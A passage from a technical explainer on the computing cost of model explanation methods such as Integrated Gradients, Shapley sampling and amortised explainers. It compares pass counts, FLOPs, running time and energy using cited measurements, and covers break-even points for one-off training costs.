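| One forward pass | 1.3 ms | 0.9 ms |
| One explanation, 74 passes | 126 ms | 93 ms |
| 10 repetitions, 740 passes | 1.29 s | 0.97 s |
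| 100 repetitions, 7,400 passes | 12.8 s | 9.7 s |

A hundred repetitions took 101 to 104 times as long as one, so the pass count was accurate to within about 4%.

Counting passes gives a less accurate estimate of the time a single explanation takes. On the CPU, 74 passes at 1.3 milliseconds each come to 96 milliseconds, but the explanation took 126. On the GPU, the same calculation gives 67 milliseconds, but the explanation took 93. The extra time may come from preparing the covered signals and combining the results. It hardly affects the comparison between one repetition and 100, because every repetition includes the same extra work.

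This was also an easy test, because all 7,400 passes were forward passes through networks of the same size, with inputs of the same length, run one at a time. The GPU was only about 1.3 times as fast as the CPU, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this sequential processing. They expect batching to reduce the GPU time substantially but did not measure it. If they had batched the 100 repetitions and left the single explanation unbatched, the ratio could have been far below 100.

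Timings in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), measured on the image classifier ViT-B/16 with one GPU, support the same conclusion for methods that use gradients or relevance propagation. One of the paper's new methods took 0.10 seconds per image. Averaging its results over 50 transformed copies of the image took 4.93 seconds, about 49 times as long. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies took 1.12 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for a single gradient, which is consistent with a factor of 50 given the rounding.

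In *Playing the Network Backward*, pass counts predict running time less well when comparing different methods. KernelSHAP ran one forward pass on each of 2,208 masked copies of the image and took 6.71 seconds. SmoothGrad made 100 passes, half of them backward. KernelSHAP made 22 times as many passes but took only six times as long, because each of its passes took about 3 milliseconds and each of SmoothGrad's took about 11.

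A backward pass takes somewhat more computation than a forward pass, which explains only part of the difference. Even if each backward pass took twice as many operations as a forward pass, KernelSHAP should still have taken about 15 times as long as SmoothGrad. Larger batches for KernelSHAP may explain the rest, though software differences could also contribute.

Two backward passes can also take different amounts of time. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation took 0.08 seconds and the plain gradient took 0.02, although both need one forward and one backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation does extra work to divide relevance at each layer, and the two methods also ran in different software packages.

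### When pass counts are comparable

The ratio of two methods' pass counts is a reliable guide to their relative use of computing resources when the passes go through the same model, or models of the same size and design, with inputs of the same length. The methods should also have the same mix of forward and backward passes, the same batching and the same caching. Caching matters because a pass that reuses stored results may do only a fraction of the work. If most of the running time is spent outside the model, as it can be with ShaplEIG, pass counts don't indicate the total resources used, even when the passes are identical.

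For the film review, Integrated Gradients with 20 steps and SmoothGrad with 20 copies satisfy these conditions if the developer uses the same batch size for both. Each method's 40 passes should then take about the same time. KernelSHAP with 1,000 masks and Shapley sampling also satisfy them if both replace hidden words with padding. Shapley sampling needs about ten times as many passes, so it should take about ten times as long.

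Passes of Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling are not equivalent, because only Integrated Gradients needs backward passes. Pass counts can still show which method is faster if the gap between them is large enough. In the ViT-B/16 timings, a SmoothGrad pass took almost four times as long as a KernelSHAP pass. If the same ratio held for BERT-base, Shapley sampling would take about 70 times as long as Integrated Gradients instead of 256 times, and the developer would still choose Integrated Gradients for speed. Hiding 50 phrases one at a time takes 51 forward passes, only slightly more than the 40 passes of Integrated Gradients. With the same ratio, hiding phrases would be faster despite needing more passes, so the developer would have to time both methods.

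## Do operation counts predict running time and energy?

A FLOP count allows for the length of the input, the size of the model and the extra work in a backward pass. To convert it into seconds, the developer divides it by $R$, the number of operations the hardware actually completes per second. Multiplying by the power draw $P$ then gives joules:

$$t = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{R}, \qquad E = P\,t = \frac{P}{R} \times \text{FLOPs}$$

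If $R$ and $P$ were the same for every explainer, an explainer with half the FLOPs would always take half the time and energy. In practice, $R$ depends on which operations the program runs and how it runs them, and it is often far below the manufacturer's advertised speed.

### Why the achieved speed varies

A GPU reaches its top speed only if it has thousands of independent operations to work on at once. A network's layers must run one after another, so a deep, narrow network gives the GPU fewer independent operations at a time than a shallow, wide one with the same FLOP count.

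The GPU also has to fetch weights and activations from memory. The arithmetic intensity $I$ of a computation is the number of FLOPs it performs per byte moved. According to the roofline model, a standard way of estimating the limits of a chip with memory bandwidth $B$ (in bytes per second), the achieved speed cannot exceed

$$R \le \min(R_{\text{peak}},\; I \times B)$$

The first feed-forward matrix in a layer of BERT-base, for example, has 768 × 3,072 weights, or 9.4 megabytes at four bytes each. Multiplying it by the vectors of all 512 tokens takes 2.4 GFLOPs and moves about 17 megabytes, so the arithmetic intensity is about 140 FLOPs per byte. On a hypothetical GPU with a peak of 100 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of one terabyte per second, this takes at least 24 microseconds, and the arithmetic is the bottleneck. With a single token, the GPU still has to read every weight, so the intensity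 falls to 0.5 and the multiplication takes at least 9.4 microseconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for memory. Processing 512 tokens takes 512 times as many operations as processing one, but only about two and a half times as long.

Numerical precision affects both limits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, just like multiplying two 32-bit numbers, but it moves half as many bytes, and many GPUs have faster circuits for it. The CPU also has to prepare and launch each step before the GPU can start on it, and the FLOP count doesn't include this software overhead.

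### Equal operations, unequal times

These effects can change which model appears more efficient. Dehghani and colleagues compared image classifiers by accuracy, FLOPs, parameters and speed. EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, were the most accurate for a given number of FLOPs, but Swin transformers were the most accurate for a given speed on a V100 GPU. EfficientNet's design came from an automated search that favoured low FLOP counts, which may explain why the networks do better on that measure than on speed.

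The same problem arises with single layers. A convolutional layer applies one set of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image. Asperti and colleagues timed four such layers on a laptop GPU. Each took 328 million FLOPs, because the layers with more positions had fewer weights.

| Positions | Weights (millions) | Measured time (ms) | Time predicted by the corrected count (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
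| 1 | 164 | 6.39 | 6.15 |
| 2 | 82 | 3.22 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 41 | 1.63 | 1.85 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The slowest layer took 14 times as long as the fastest. Asperti and colleagues attribute the difference to parallelism, since a GPU can process many positions at the same time. They therefore multiply the FLOP count by a correction factor and call the result α-FLOPs. For $S$ positions and a filter $K$ pixels wide, the factor is

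$$\alpha_K(S) = \left( \beta_K + (1 - \beta_K)\, \frac{S_K}{S} \right)^{\gamma_K}$$

$S_K$ is 1 for a one-pixel filter and grows slowly with the filter's width. $\beta_K$ and $\gamma_K$ come from fitting the formula to timings on a particular GPU. With $\beta_K = 1$ the factor is 1, which leaves the ordinary FLOP count. With $\beta_K = 0$ and $\gamma_K = 1$ the factor is $S_K / S$, so additional positions take no extra time. The fitted $\beta_K$ for one-pixel filters was 0.02, close to the second case.

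Memory traffic may explain these four timings just as well. At four bytes per weight, they all correspond to reading weights at 90 to 103 gigabytes per second. The time seems to depend on how many weights the GPU had to fetch and hardly at all on the number of operations.

Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU with 16 times as many cores as the original one. The experiments ran about ten times as fast, which they attribute partly to the newer GPU's support for a reduced-precision number format. Layers with equal FLOP counts still took different amounts of time. When Barba Roque and Cruz widened the filter and shrank the image to keep the count constant, the time rose roughly with the square of the filter's width.

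Barba Roque and Cruz also found irregularities that no smooth formula would capture. For layers with 150 channels (the numbers a layer stores for each position), the running time dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the filter was more than 19 pixels wide. Above that width, they ran faster than layers with 100 channels, which need less than half as many operations. In another series, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17% to 20% faster than the others, so adding a channel could shorten the running time. They think the likely causes are the GPU's cache and NVIDIA's software, which switches between convolution algorithms depending on input size.

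The correction worked poorly on the newer GPU. It came within about 5% of the measured times for a series like the one in the table, but it underestimated most of the others, in one series by about half. One reason is that the formula has no term for the number of channels, which strongly affected the time on the RTX 4090. The replication does not establish whether the formula is at fault, though, because Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess how to do the fitting, and their reconstruction may have caused some of the error. Asperti and colleagues had published neither their timing code nor the data behind the fit, and their published code multiplies the predictions by an unexplained constant.

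### Software overhead

BERT's FLOP count can be just as misleading when the GPU processes one text at a time, even though BERT contains no convolutions. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) timed forward passes of BERT in PyTorch on an RTX 8000 GPU in *The Framework Tax*. The FLOP counts below come from the formula for BERT-base, adjusted for the wider model in the last row.

| Input | Model | GFLOPs | Time (ms) |
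|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 128 tokens | BERT-base | 22 | 13.6 |
| Four texts of 128 tokens | BERT-base | 89 | 13.4 |
| One text of 512 tokens | BERT-base | 97 | 13.4 |
| One text of 128 tokens | Twice as wide | 88 | 13.4 |

Quadrupling the operations did not change the running time, because the CPU needed about 13 milliseconds to launch all the model's steps, and the GPU finished each step before the next one arrived. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues call the lost time the framework tax, after the software frameworks, such as PyTorch, that cause it.

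The overhead can cancel out the time saved by using fewer FLOPs, or even make a model slower. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it moves through the layers and needs 42% fewer operations than BERT, but it took longer to run because the shortening adds steps. Each extra layer adds overhead, so when overhead dominates, Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues consider the number of layers a better guide to running time than the number of FLOPs. Faster hardware and lower precision don't help in that case. A single BERT input took longer on an A100 GPU than on the older V100, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

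The same limit can affect an explainer. Deleting the hidden words in Shapley sampling roughly halves the operations compared with padding, but would probably save no time if the developer ran the texts one at a time on an RTX 8000.

Larger batches give the GPU enough work to hide the overhead, and above a batch size of 16 the choice of software made little difference to running time. Software that compiles the whole model in advance, such as ONNX Runtime, also reduces the overhead. But even with large batches, FLOPs predicted running time poorly across different designs, because some types of operation take longer than others.

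### Energy measurements

*The Framework Tax* covers only running time, and a GPU waiting for instructions usually draws less power than a busy one. Energy measurements still show similar gaps. Alizadeh and Castor (2024), in a study also titled *Green AI*, ran BERT-base on 25,000 film reviews on a laptop with an RTX 3070 GPU. They added up CPU and GPU energy after subtracting idle power.

| How the model ran | Time (s) | Energy (J) | Energy per review (J) |
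|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, one review at a time | 159 | 9,892 | 0.40 |
| PyTorch, batches of 64 | 42 | 2,881 | 0.12 |
| ONNX Runtime, batches of 64 | 25 | 1,767 | 0.07 |

The first run used 5.6 times as much energy as the last run, though both classified the same reviews with the same model. Batching does not reduce the FLOPs, and may raise them if the program pads shorter reviews to the length of the longest in the batch. Across all the models and settings that Alizadeh and Castor tested, the rank correlation between time and energy was 0.99, so running time predicted energy very well on that laptop.

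In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) compared the energy language models use to generate text with an ideal figure based on FLOPs. The ideal is the energy an RTX A6000 GPU would use if it ran at its rated 309.7 TFLOP/s while drawing its rated 300 watts, or about one joule per TFLOP. The researchers measured the GPU's energy use on batches with various input and output lengths, then used the results to estimate the total energy for three records of real requests.

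| Requests | Energy relative to the ideal, PyTorch | Energy relative to the ideal, vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations (BurstGPT) | 6.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Long conversations (Azure) | 5.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Code completion (Azure) | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |

vLLM is software designed to run language models efficiently. The code requests probably come closest to the ideal because they combine long inputs with very short outputs, 2,511 and 23 tokens on average. A model reads all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps the GPU busy, but it generates output one token at a time and has to read its weights again for each. A single ratio of joules to FLOPs would therefore be wrong by a factor of up to three between types of request, even on the same GPU with the same software.

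Models with similar FLOP counts can also differ in energy use. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model, uses about as many parameters per token as the ordinary 1-billion-parameter OLMo model but needed up to 54% more energy, mainly because the software runs expert layers more slowly than ordinary ones. The correlation between time and energy holds only while the hardware stays the same. Spreading a fixed workload for an 8-billion-parameter model over four GPUs cut the running time by 61% but raised the energy by 55%.

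The most direct test of FLOPs as a stand-in for energy used much smaller models. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) trained small models to imitate GraphCodeBERT, a version of BERT for program code, on two tasks. They used an automated search to select designs with different balances of accuracy, size, robustness and FLOPs. They then ran each design 20 times on an RTX 4090 and recorded the median combined energy use of the CPU and GPU.

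On the first task, recognising duplicated code, FLOPs and energy had no significant relationship. One model with 0.20 GFLOPs used 8,001 joules to process the test set, while another with 2.4 GFLOPs used 4,423. On the second task, finding security vulnerabilities, models with more FLOPs generally used more energy, but with large exceptions. A model with 1.16 GFLOPs used 41,122 joules, while one with 5.27 GFLOPs used 11,945.

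*The Framework Tax* suggests a reason for the difference between the tasks. The models selected for duplicated code all had a single layer, so their launch overhead was probably similar, and widening that layer may have taken little extra energy. The vulnerability models varied in depth, and adding layers raises both FLOPs and overhead. The number of attention heads was closely related to energy on both tasks. Splitting the same vectors among more heads barely changes the FLOP count, but each head may have to write its own table of comparisons between tokens to memory.

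Barba Roque and colleagues then repeated the search using predicted energy instead of FLOPs. For duplicated code, where FLOPs had been a poor guide to energy, the median energy of the resulting models fell from 5,356 to 3,605 joules, even though their median FLOP count rose from 0.79 to 0.98 billion. On the vulnerability task, where FLOPs had been a better guide, the new models used more energy than the old ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

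### Explaining one fixed model

Nearly all this evidence compares different models, or the same model running in different ways. Someone choosing an explainer usually has one trained model and wants to know how much computation each explainer will run on it. FLOPs are more reliable for that purpose. Barba Roque and Cruz cite a 2020 study by Peter Henderson and colleagues, who found little correlation between FLOPs and energy across types of image classifier but a significant one within each type. Dehghani and colleagues also write that most measures of efficiency correlate among variants of one model family.

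Their timings of ViT-Base, an image model with as many layers as BERT-base and the same layer width, give an idea of the accuracy. ViT-Base cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token, so smaller patches mean longer inputs.

| Patch width (pixels) | Tokens | GFLOPs | Time per image (ms) | GFLOPs per ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 785 | 78.5 | 7.17 | 11.0 |
| 16 | 197 | 17.6 | 1.30 | 13.6 |
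| 32 | 50 | 4.4 | 0.39 | 11.3 |
| 64 | 17 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 8.5 |

The longest input requires 84 times as many operations as the shortest and takes 65 times as long to run. The number of operations performed per second varies by a factor of only 1.6 across that range.

KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling are even easier to compare. Both run BERT-base forward on texts of 512 tokens, so with the same batch size they should have nearly the same $R$ and $P$. These cancel, so the ratio of the FLOP counts is also the ratio of the energies. Adding backward passes makes the estimate less accurate, as in the ViT-B/16 timings of SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP.

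Explainers that run a second model are further from this favourable case. An amortised explainer the size of BERT-base needs a fortieth of the FLOPs of Integrated Gradients, but if it explains one review at a time, the CPU may take almost as long to launch its single pass as the GPU takes to compute it. Integrated Gradients can spread the launch overhead over a batch of 20 blends, so the amortised explainer would be less than 40 times faster. The generative network that Zhang and colleagues use to draw a path for Integrated Gradients may also run at a different speed from the classifier it helps to explain.

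Methods that use higher-order gradients, such as Zhang and Wang's correction to attribution patching, differentiate the backward pass itself. This requires storing more activations, which can force smaller batches. Some fast attention routines do not support second derivatives, so the software has to use slower ones. FLOPs are also a poor guide to the running time of explainers that run many tiny batches, such as those that adjust their input step by step, because overhead may take up much of the time when they explain a single review.

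### The film review in joules

Shapley sampling with 20 permutations takes about 990 TFLOPs for the review. The table estimates the running time and energy of this run under two hypothetical conditions. In the first, large batches keep the GPU busy. In the second, the GPU achieves a tenth of the speed but still draws half the power, because a chip keeps drawing power while it waits for data or instructions.

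| | Busy GPU | Underused GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved speed | 100 TFLOP/s | 10 TFLOP/s |
| Power | 300 W | 150 W |
| Time | 9.9 s | 99 s |
| Energy | 3.0 kJ | 14.9 kJ |
| Energy per pass | 0.29 J | 1.45 J |
| Share of a 60-watt-hour battery | 1.4% | 6.9% |

The number of operations is identical, but the energy differs by a factor of five.

Both totals are far below the 138 kilojoules calculated using the 13.5 joules per pass taken from AST-T5. At 13.5 joules per pass, BERT-base would perform only about 7 GFLOPs per joule, compared with 333 and 67 in the two conditions here. Alizadeh and Castor's measurements of 0.07 to 0.40 joules per review also suggest that 13.5 is much too high for BERT-base, even allowing for the fact that film reviews tend to be shorter than 512 tokens (the IMDB reviews that Fernandez, Na and colleagues sampled average 292). Applying one model's energy per token to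 another can evidently give a result that is wrong by more than a factor of ten.

Published conversion factors give lower totals. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) suggests about 2 TFLOPs per joule for an H100 GPU, including data-centre overhead, and recommends using the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. At that rate, the Shapley run would use about 500 joules. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) divides a GPU's rated power by its peak speed and by a utilisation factor, typically 0.3 to 0.6 for inference. For an RTX A6000, this gives 1.6 to 3.2 kilojoules. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) also makes separate estimates of the energy for reading weights and for storing and reading attention data, but its method is for language models on H100-class GPUs.

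The explainer with the lower FLOP count also uses less energy if the FLOP counts differ by a larger factor than the energy per FLOP. Suppose Integrated Gradients, at 3.9 TFLOPs, runs on the underused GPU while Shapley sampling runs on the busy one. Integrated Gradients then uses 59 joules and Shapley sampling about 3,000. Shapley sampling takes about 256 times as many FLOPs but uses only about 50 times as much energy. Hiding 50 phrases one at a time takes 4.9 TFLOPs, only a quarter more than Integrated Gradients. If both run on the busy GPU, Integrated Gradients uses 12 joules and hiding phrases uses 15. If only Integrated Gradients runs on the underused GPU, it uses 59 joules, four times as much as hiding phrases.

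## Should training and other one-off costs be counted?

An amortised explainer the size of BERT-base needs 0.097 TFLOPs for the film review, a fortieth of what Integrated Gradients needs. This figure leaves out everything the developer had to compute before the explainer could produce its first scores. If $F$ is that one-off cost and $c$ the cost of each explanation, then $N$ explanations cost

$$C(N) = F + cN$$

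in passes, FLOPs, joules or seconds. The average cost per explanation is $F/N + c$, which gets closer to $c$ the more often the developer uses the explainer.

If explainer A has the higher one-off cost and explainer B the higher cost per explanation, their totals are equal at the break-even point

$$N^* = \frac{F_A - F_B}{c_B - c_A}$$

A uses fewer resources in total than B only above this number. Work that both explainers share, such as training the classifier, cancels out.

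For the film reviews, let B be the original explainer and A an amortised one that the developer trains on $M$ reviews for $E$ epochs. Each training review needs a set of scores from the original as its target, which costs $c_B$, and then three forward-equivalents per epoch. Once trained, the amortised explainer costs one forward-equivalent per review, so

$$N^* = \frac{M\,(c_B + 3E)}{c_B - 1}$$

The table gives the number of reviews at which the amortised explainer becomes cheaper, for 25,000 training reviews and ten epochs.

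| Original explainer | All one-off costs counted | Targets needed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (40) | 44,872 | 19,231 |
| Shapley value sampling (10,240) | 25,076 | 74 |

In the first column of results, the break-even point can never be lower than 25,000 reviews, because producing the targets already takes as much compute as explaining 25,000 reviews directly. The last column applies if the developer had to explain those reviews anyway. In that case, only the training takes extra compute, and the break-even point is the number of further reviews needed to offset it, which is 74 for Shapley sampling.

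### Reasons for leaving one-off costs out, and for counting them

Someone who downloads a finished explainer did not have to train it and only needs to know $c$. The same is true of a developer who has already trained one and is deciding whether to explain another review, because that decision doesn't change the compute already used for training. The average $F/N$ is also hard to calculate, because a researcher who publishes a method would have to guess how many explanations other people will produce with it.

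But a researcher who reports only $c$ can make it almost as small as they like by doing the work earlier. In the extreme case, they compute Shapley scores for 25,000 reviews in advance and store them. Looking up an explanation then takes no passes, although computing the stored scores took 256 million.

Training and other one-off work also tend to be repeated. When the developer retrains the classifier on new reviews, the amortised explainer describes a model no longer in use, so $N$ should include only the explanations produced before the next retraining. A film site that explains 1,000 reviews a day and retrains every month produces about 30,000 explanations between retrainings. That is too few to justify amortising Integrated Gradients under the assumptions above, unless the site can update the old explainer with much less work.

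### The Empirical Explainers experiment

Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained four amortised explainers, two to imitate Integrated Gradients and two to imitate Shapley value sampling. For each one, they copied the classifier's network, replaced its last layer with one that returns a score for each token position, and trained the copy to minimise the mean squared error between its scores and those of the original explainer. The classifiers rated film reviews (BERT), judged how two sentences relate logically (XLNet), assigned topics to news articles (RoBERTa) and detected paraphrases (ELECTRA). Their F1 scores were between 0.90 and 0.94.

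| Classifier and test set | Original explainer | Generating targets | Training | Test set, original | Test set, amortised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25,000 film reviews (IMDB) | Integrated Gradients | 6 h 22 min | under 4 h | 7 h 17 min | 7 min 14 s |
| XLNet, 10,000 sentence pairs (SNLI) | Shapley sampling | over 600 h | under 7 h | 48 h 22 min | 2 min 5 s |
| RoBERTa, 7,600 news articles | Integrated Gradients | over 31 h | under 2 h 15 min | over 2 h 15 min | 3 min 16 s |
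| ELECTRA, 8,000 sentence pairs | Shapley sampling | over 126 h | under 1 h | over 18 h | 2 min 19 s |

Generating the targets took longer than training in all four cases. For XLNet, generating them took so long that only about 100,000 of the available training pairs were used.

To judge the amortised explainer's accuracy, Schwarzenberg and colleagues ran the original explainers with fewer steps or permutations and measured how far the results were from the full-length scores. For BERT, Integrated Gradients needed more than five of its 20 steps to get closer than the amortised explainer did. For RoBERTa, it needed 18 of 25. Shapley sampling needed more than ten of 20 permutations for XLNet, and for ELECTRA even 19 were not enough. Individual amortised scores could still be badly wrong. In one favourable film review, the amortised explainer gave "tormented" a strongly negative score, but Integrated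 Gradients did not. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the amortised explainer had learned how such words usually affect the prediction and applied that where it didn't fit.

They conclude that the amortised explainer quickly makes up for the time spent training it, but this is much less clear once the targets are included. For BERT, Integrated Gradients took about 1.05 seconds per review and the amortised explainer 0.017. Counting only training, which took up to four hours, the break-even point is at most about 14,000 reviews. Adding the 6 hours and 22 minutes for the targets raises it to about 36,000, which is more than the whole test set of 25,000. Explaining the test set would have taken 7¼ hours with Integrated Gradients but might have taken 10½ with the amortised explainer. For XLNet, the break-even point is roughly 125,000 sentence pairs. A research project might not need that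 many explanations, though a busy service could.

The BERT timings also allow a comparison between passes and time, because both explainers ran on the same type of GPU, a Titan V. The amortised explainer needs one pass, while Integrated Gradients needs 40 or 50, depending on whether it used 20 steps, as the body of the paper says, or 25, as the appendix says. Integrated Gradients took 60 times as long. The time ratio is probably larger than the pass ratio because only the amortised explainer processed reviews in batches, though slower backward passes could also account for part of the difference. The software may have batched the blends of each review, which would explain why the gap isn't wider.

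The two explainers for XLNet also ran on the same type of GPU, and the original took about 1,400 times as long as the amortised one. The paper gives pass counts for only two sentence pairs, which took 380 and 700 passes. If these pairs are typical, the saving is again larger in time than in passes. The RoBERTa and ELECTRA timings can't be used for this comparison because the original and amortised explainers ran on different GPUs.

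### Training on cheap, inaccurate targets

The rule that the break-even point must exceed the number of training examples holds only if each target takes as much computation as a finished explanation. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained explainers on targets that took much less computation. They computed these targets using KernelSHAP with as few as 512 masked copies of each image, which gives very noisy scores for its 196 patches.

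Noise of this kind does little harm as long as it is right on average. If $a$ stands for the true scores, $\tilde a$ for the noisy targets and $a_\theta$ for the predictions of the model, then unbiased noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_\theta - \tilde a \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_\theta - a \rVert^2 + \text{variance of the noise}$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so training on noisy targets leads towards the same predictions as training on exact ones. If two nearly identical images have noisy scores of 0.3 and 0.5 for the same patch, a model that cannot distinguish them does best by predicting 0.4, which is probably closer to the true score than either.

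Training doesn't average out systematic errors in the targets. Covert and colleagues also tried targets from SGD-Shapley, an estimator that is biased but often had the lowest squared error of the three they tested. The model they trained on these targets was less accurate than the targets.

They also counted the FLOPs for everything they considered relevant, including the targets and the training. One pass through the image classifier, a ViT-Base, takes 17.6 GFLOPs. The amortised explainer is slightly larger and takes 21.3. In each epoch, every image requires a forward pass, a backward pass of twice that size and a share of the work of updating 105 million parameters. They count 19 operations per parameter for the update, which the 64 images in a batch share. In units of one classifier evaluation, an epoch therefore costs

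$$\frac{3 \times 21.3 + 0.105 \times 19/64}{17.6} \approx 3.65$$

per image. Fifty epochs come to about 182 evaluations, a small amount next to the 512 for the targets.

The test compared KernelSHAP alone with an amortised explainer at equal total compute. KernelSHAP used 2,440 evaluations per image, the default for 196 features in the original software. The amortised explainer was trained on targets based on 2,257 evaluations per image, and the remaining compute was used for up to 50 epochs of training. The amortised explainer had the lower error on every data set tested, from 250 to 10,000 images.

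With 512 evaluations per target, the amortised explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000, which Covert and colleagues describe as a speed-up of about 40. Adding 50 epochs of training reduces it to about 29. The break-even point follows from the same figures. They had 9,469 training images, so the one-off cost was

$$9{,}469 \times (512 + 182.5) \approx 6.6 \text{ million evaluations}$$

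and each later explanation costs 1.2. How soon this pays off depends on what the developer would have done otherwise.

| KernelSHAP evaluations per image | Break-even point (images) |
|---|---|
| 512 | 12,875 |
| 2,440 | 2,697 |
| 20,000 | 329 |

Only the last row compares explanations of similar accuracy, and there the break-even point is far below the number of training images. (The figure of 20,000 seems to come from images used in training. On new images, the amortised explainer was also more accurate than KernelSHAP for the same computation with most sizes of training set, but the exact break-even point may differ.)

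Covert and colleagues' FLOP formula omits the targets they computed for another 1,962 images to decide when to stop training. Including these adds about 15% to the one-off computation and moves the last break-even point from 329 to about 380. Their account also leaves out the earlier training of the classifier on images with missing patches, which enabled it to handle KernelSHAP's masked copies. A developer whose classifier had not been trained on such images would need to do that training too.

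### Importance scores that require retraining

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) measures how much a model's error rises when it has to do without a feature altogether. A researcher removes the feature's column from the data, trains the model again and compares the two errors:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \text{error without feature } j - \text{error with all features}$$

With 100 features, this takes 100 additional training runs. For large networks that is usually out of the question.

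Tabular foundation models avoid the retraining. TabPFN, for example, is a transformer that its developers trained once, on about 10 million synthetic data sets. A user gives it a table of training data and the rows to predict, and it returns the predictions in one forward pass without changing its weights. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* that "retraining" such a model without a feature is just another forward pass with that feature's column removed.

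A blog post based on their paper, *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, has some measurements. It compares LOCO with permutation importance, which shuffles a column and runs the unchanged model again. On a random forest, LOCO took ten times as long. On TabICL, another tabular foundation model, the two took about the same time. The forest was still much faster in total, though, because foundation models do at prediction time what other models do in training. Permutation importance for a table of only 1,000 rows took 104 seconds on a laptop with TabICL. (The two scores also mean different things, since LOCO compares two models and permutation importance examines one.)

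The post leaves out pre-training on the grounds that it looks at costs from the user's side. That seems right for someone who downloads the model and uses it on a few tables. The developers' 10 million data sets would matter to a company deciding whether to train its own foundation model.

Shapley values have a version that retrains the model for every set of features, and tabular foundation models make this practical too. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a method that runs TabPFN separately for each set, with only those features in the training table. Whether this saves computation over the usual approximation depends on how many rows need explaining. Rundel and colleagues give the scaling for both. With $n$ training rows, $m$ rows to explain, $k$ feature sets and $L$ values to fill each gap, the work is proportional to

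$$k\,(n^2 + nm) \ \text{ with retraining}, \qquad n^2 + nmkL \ \text{ with filled gaps}$$

The $n^2$ term is the work of reading the training table, which all the rows in a pass share. Retraining reads a new table for each feature set, so it has more fixed work, but it does not need $L$ copies of every row. The two expressions are equal at about $n/(L-1)$ rows, which is ten rows with 1,000 training rows and 100 filled copies. Retraining takes ten times as much work as filling gaps for a single row, but a fiftieth as much for 1,000 rows. The second expression assumes that everything fits into one pass. Rundel and colleagues note that it usually doesn't, and the program then has to read the table repeatedly, which favours retraining even for a few rows.

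### One expensive explanation, then nearly free ones

*Rule of Thumb* fits a single additive model to a system's outputs on a whole data set, hiding features at random during the fitting. It then explains a case by reading off the scores for that case's features. In the test on court cases, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds without a GPU, and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per case. From these numbers, the paper claims that its method can produce 13 million further explanations in the time SHAP takes to produce one more.

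That is a ratio of the costs per explanation, $c$, and the paper says it holds only asymptotically. For the 101 cases in the comparison, the total times were about 1,160 and 133,000 seconds, a ratio of 115. The developer would need about 116 million explanations before the average time per explanation came within 10% of a tenth of a millisecond.

A ratio of 115 is still large, and counting the one-off fitting time hardly weakens the argument. Fitting took less time than the average SHAP explanation, so the new method makes up that time on the first case. Some SHAP explanations were much quicker than average, but even the seven fastest together took as long as all 101 explanations from the new method.

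The method makes no extra calls to the system it explains, but it needs the system's outputs for the whole data set. A company that has already processed thousands of applications has these on file, but an auditor who starts with a new system and no records would have to run the system on the whole data set to get them.

### Recording attributions during training

Methods such as TRAK, which trace an output back to training examples, usually compute a gradient for every example after training has finished, even though training already computed such gradients and discarded them. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) saves them in compressed form during training. In each backward pass, it multiplies the activations and gradients of selected layers by small random matrices and stores the result for each example. It also collects the statistics for a curvature correction, which improves the scores and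 would otherwise require a separate pass.

Nautiyal measured the added training time for two Pythia language models on an A100 GPU. The existing tool LogIX can also record gradients during training.

| Method | Added time, 1 billion parameters | Added time, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Traceprop | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| LogIX, one pass | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| LogIX, two passes (its default) | 147.9% | not measured |

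If the smaller model took ten hours to train, Traceprop would add about 16 minutes. LogIX would add just over an hour in its faster setting and nearly 15 hours in its default setting. Nautiyal warns against reading the two columns as a trend with model size, because they use different number formats.

Recording during training takes extra time before the developer knows whether anyone will ask for an attribution, whereas a separate pass can wait until somebody does. In Nautiyal's timings for the smaller model, a simple separate pass takes about as long as one epoch. If training lasts one epoch, recording therefore takes less time on average when the chance of a request is above roughly 2.6%. Over ten epochs, the recording overhead applies ten times but a later pass still takes only as long as one epoch, so the threshold rises to about 26%. The separate pass in those timings covered only the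 last block of the network and had no curvature correction, so a pass that did the same work as Traceprop would take longer and lower both thresholds.

Saving a pass matters little if the attributions can't answer the user's question, and there is less evidence on their quality. On a small transformer, Traceprop did as well as the best version of LogIX. With a pretrained model of 160 million parameters, Nautiyal could not distinguish any of the methods from noise, and the size of the gradient alone worked as well for finding mislabelled examples.

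### Sparse autoencoders

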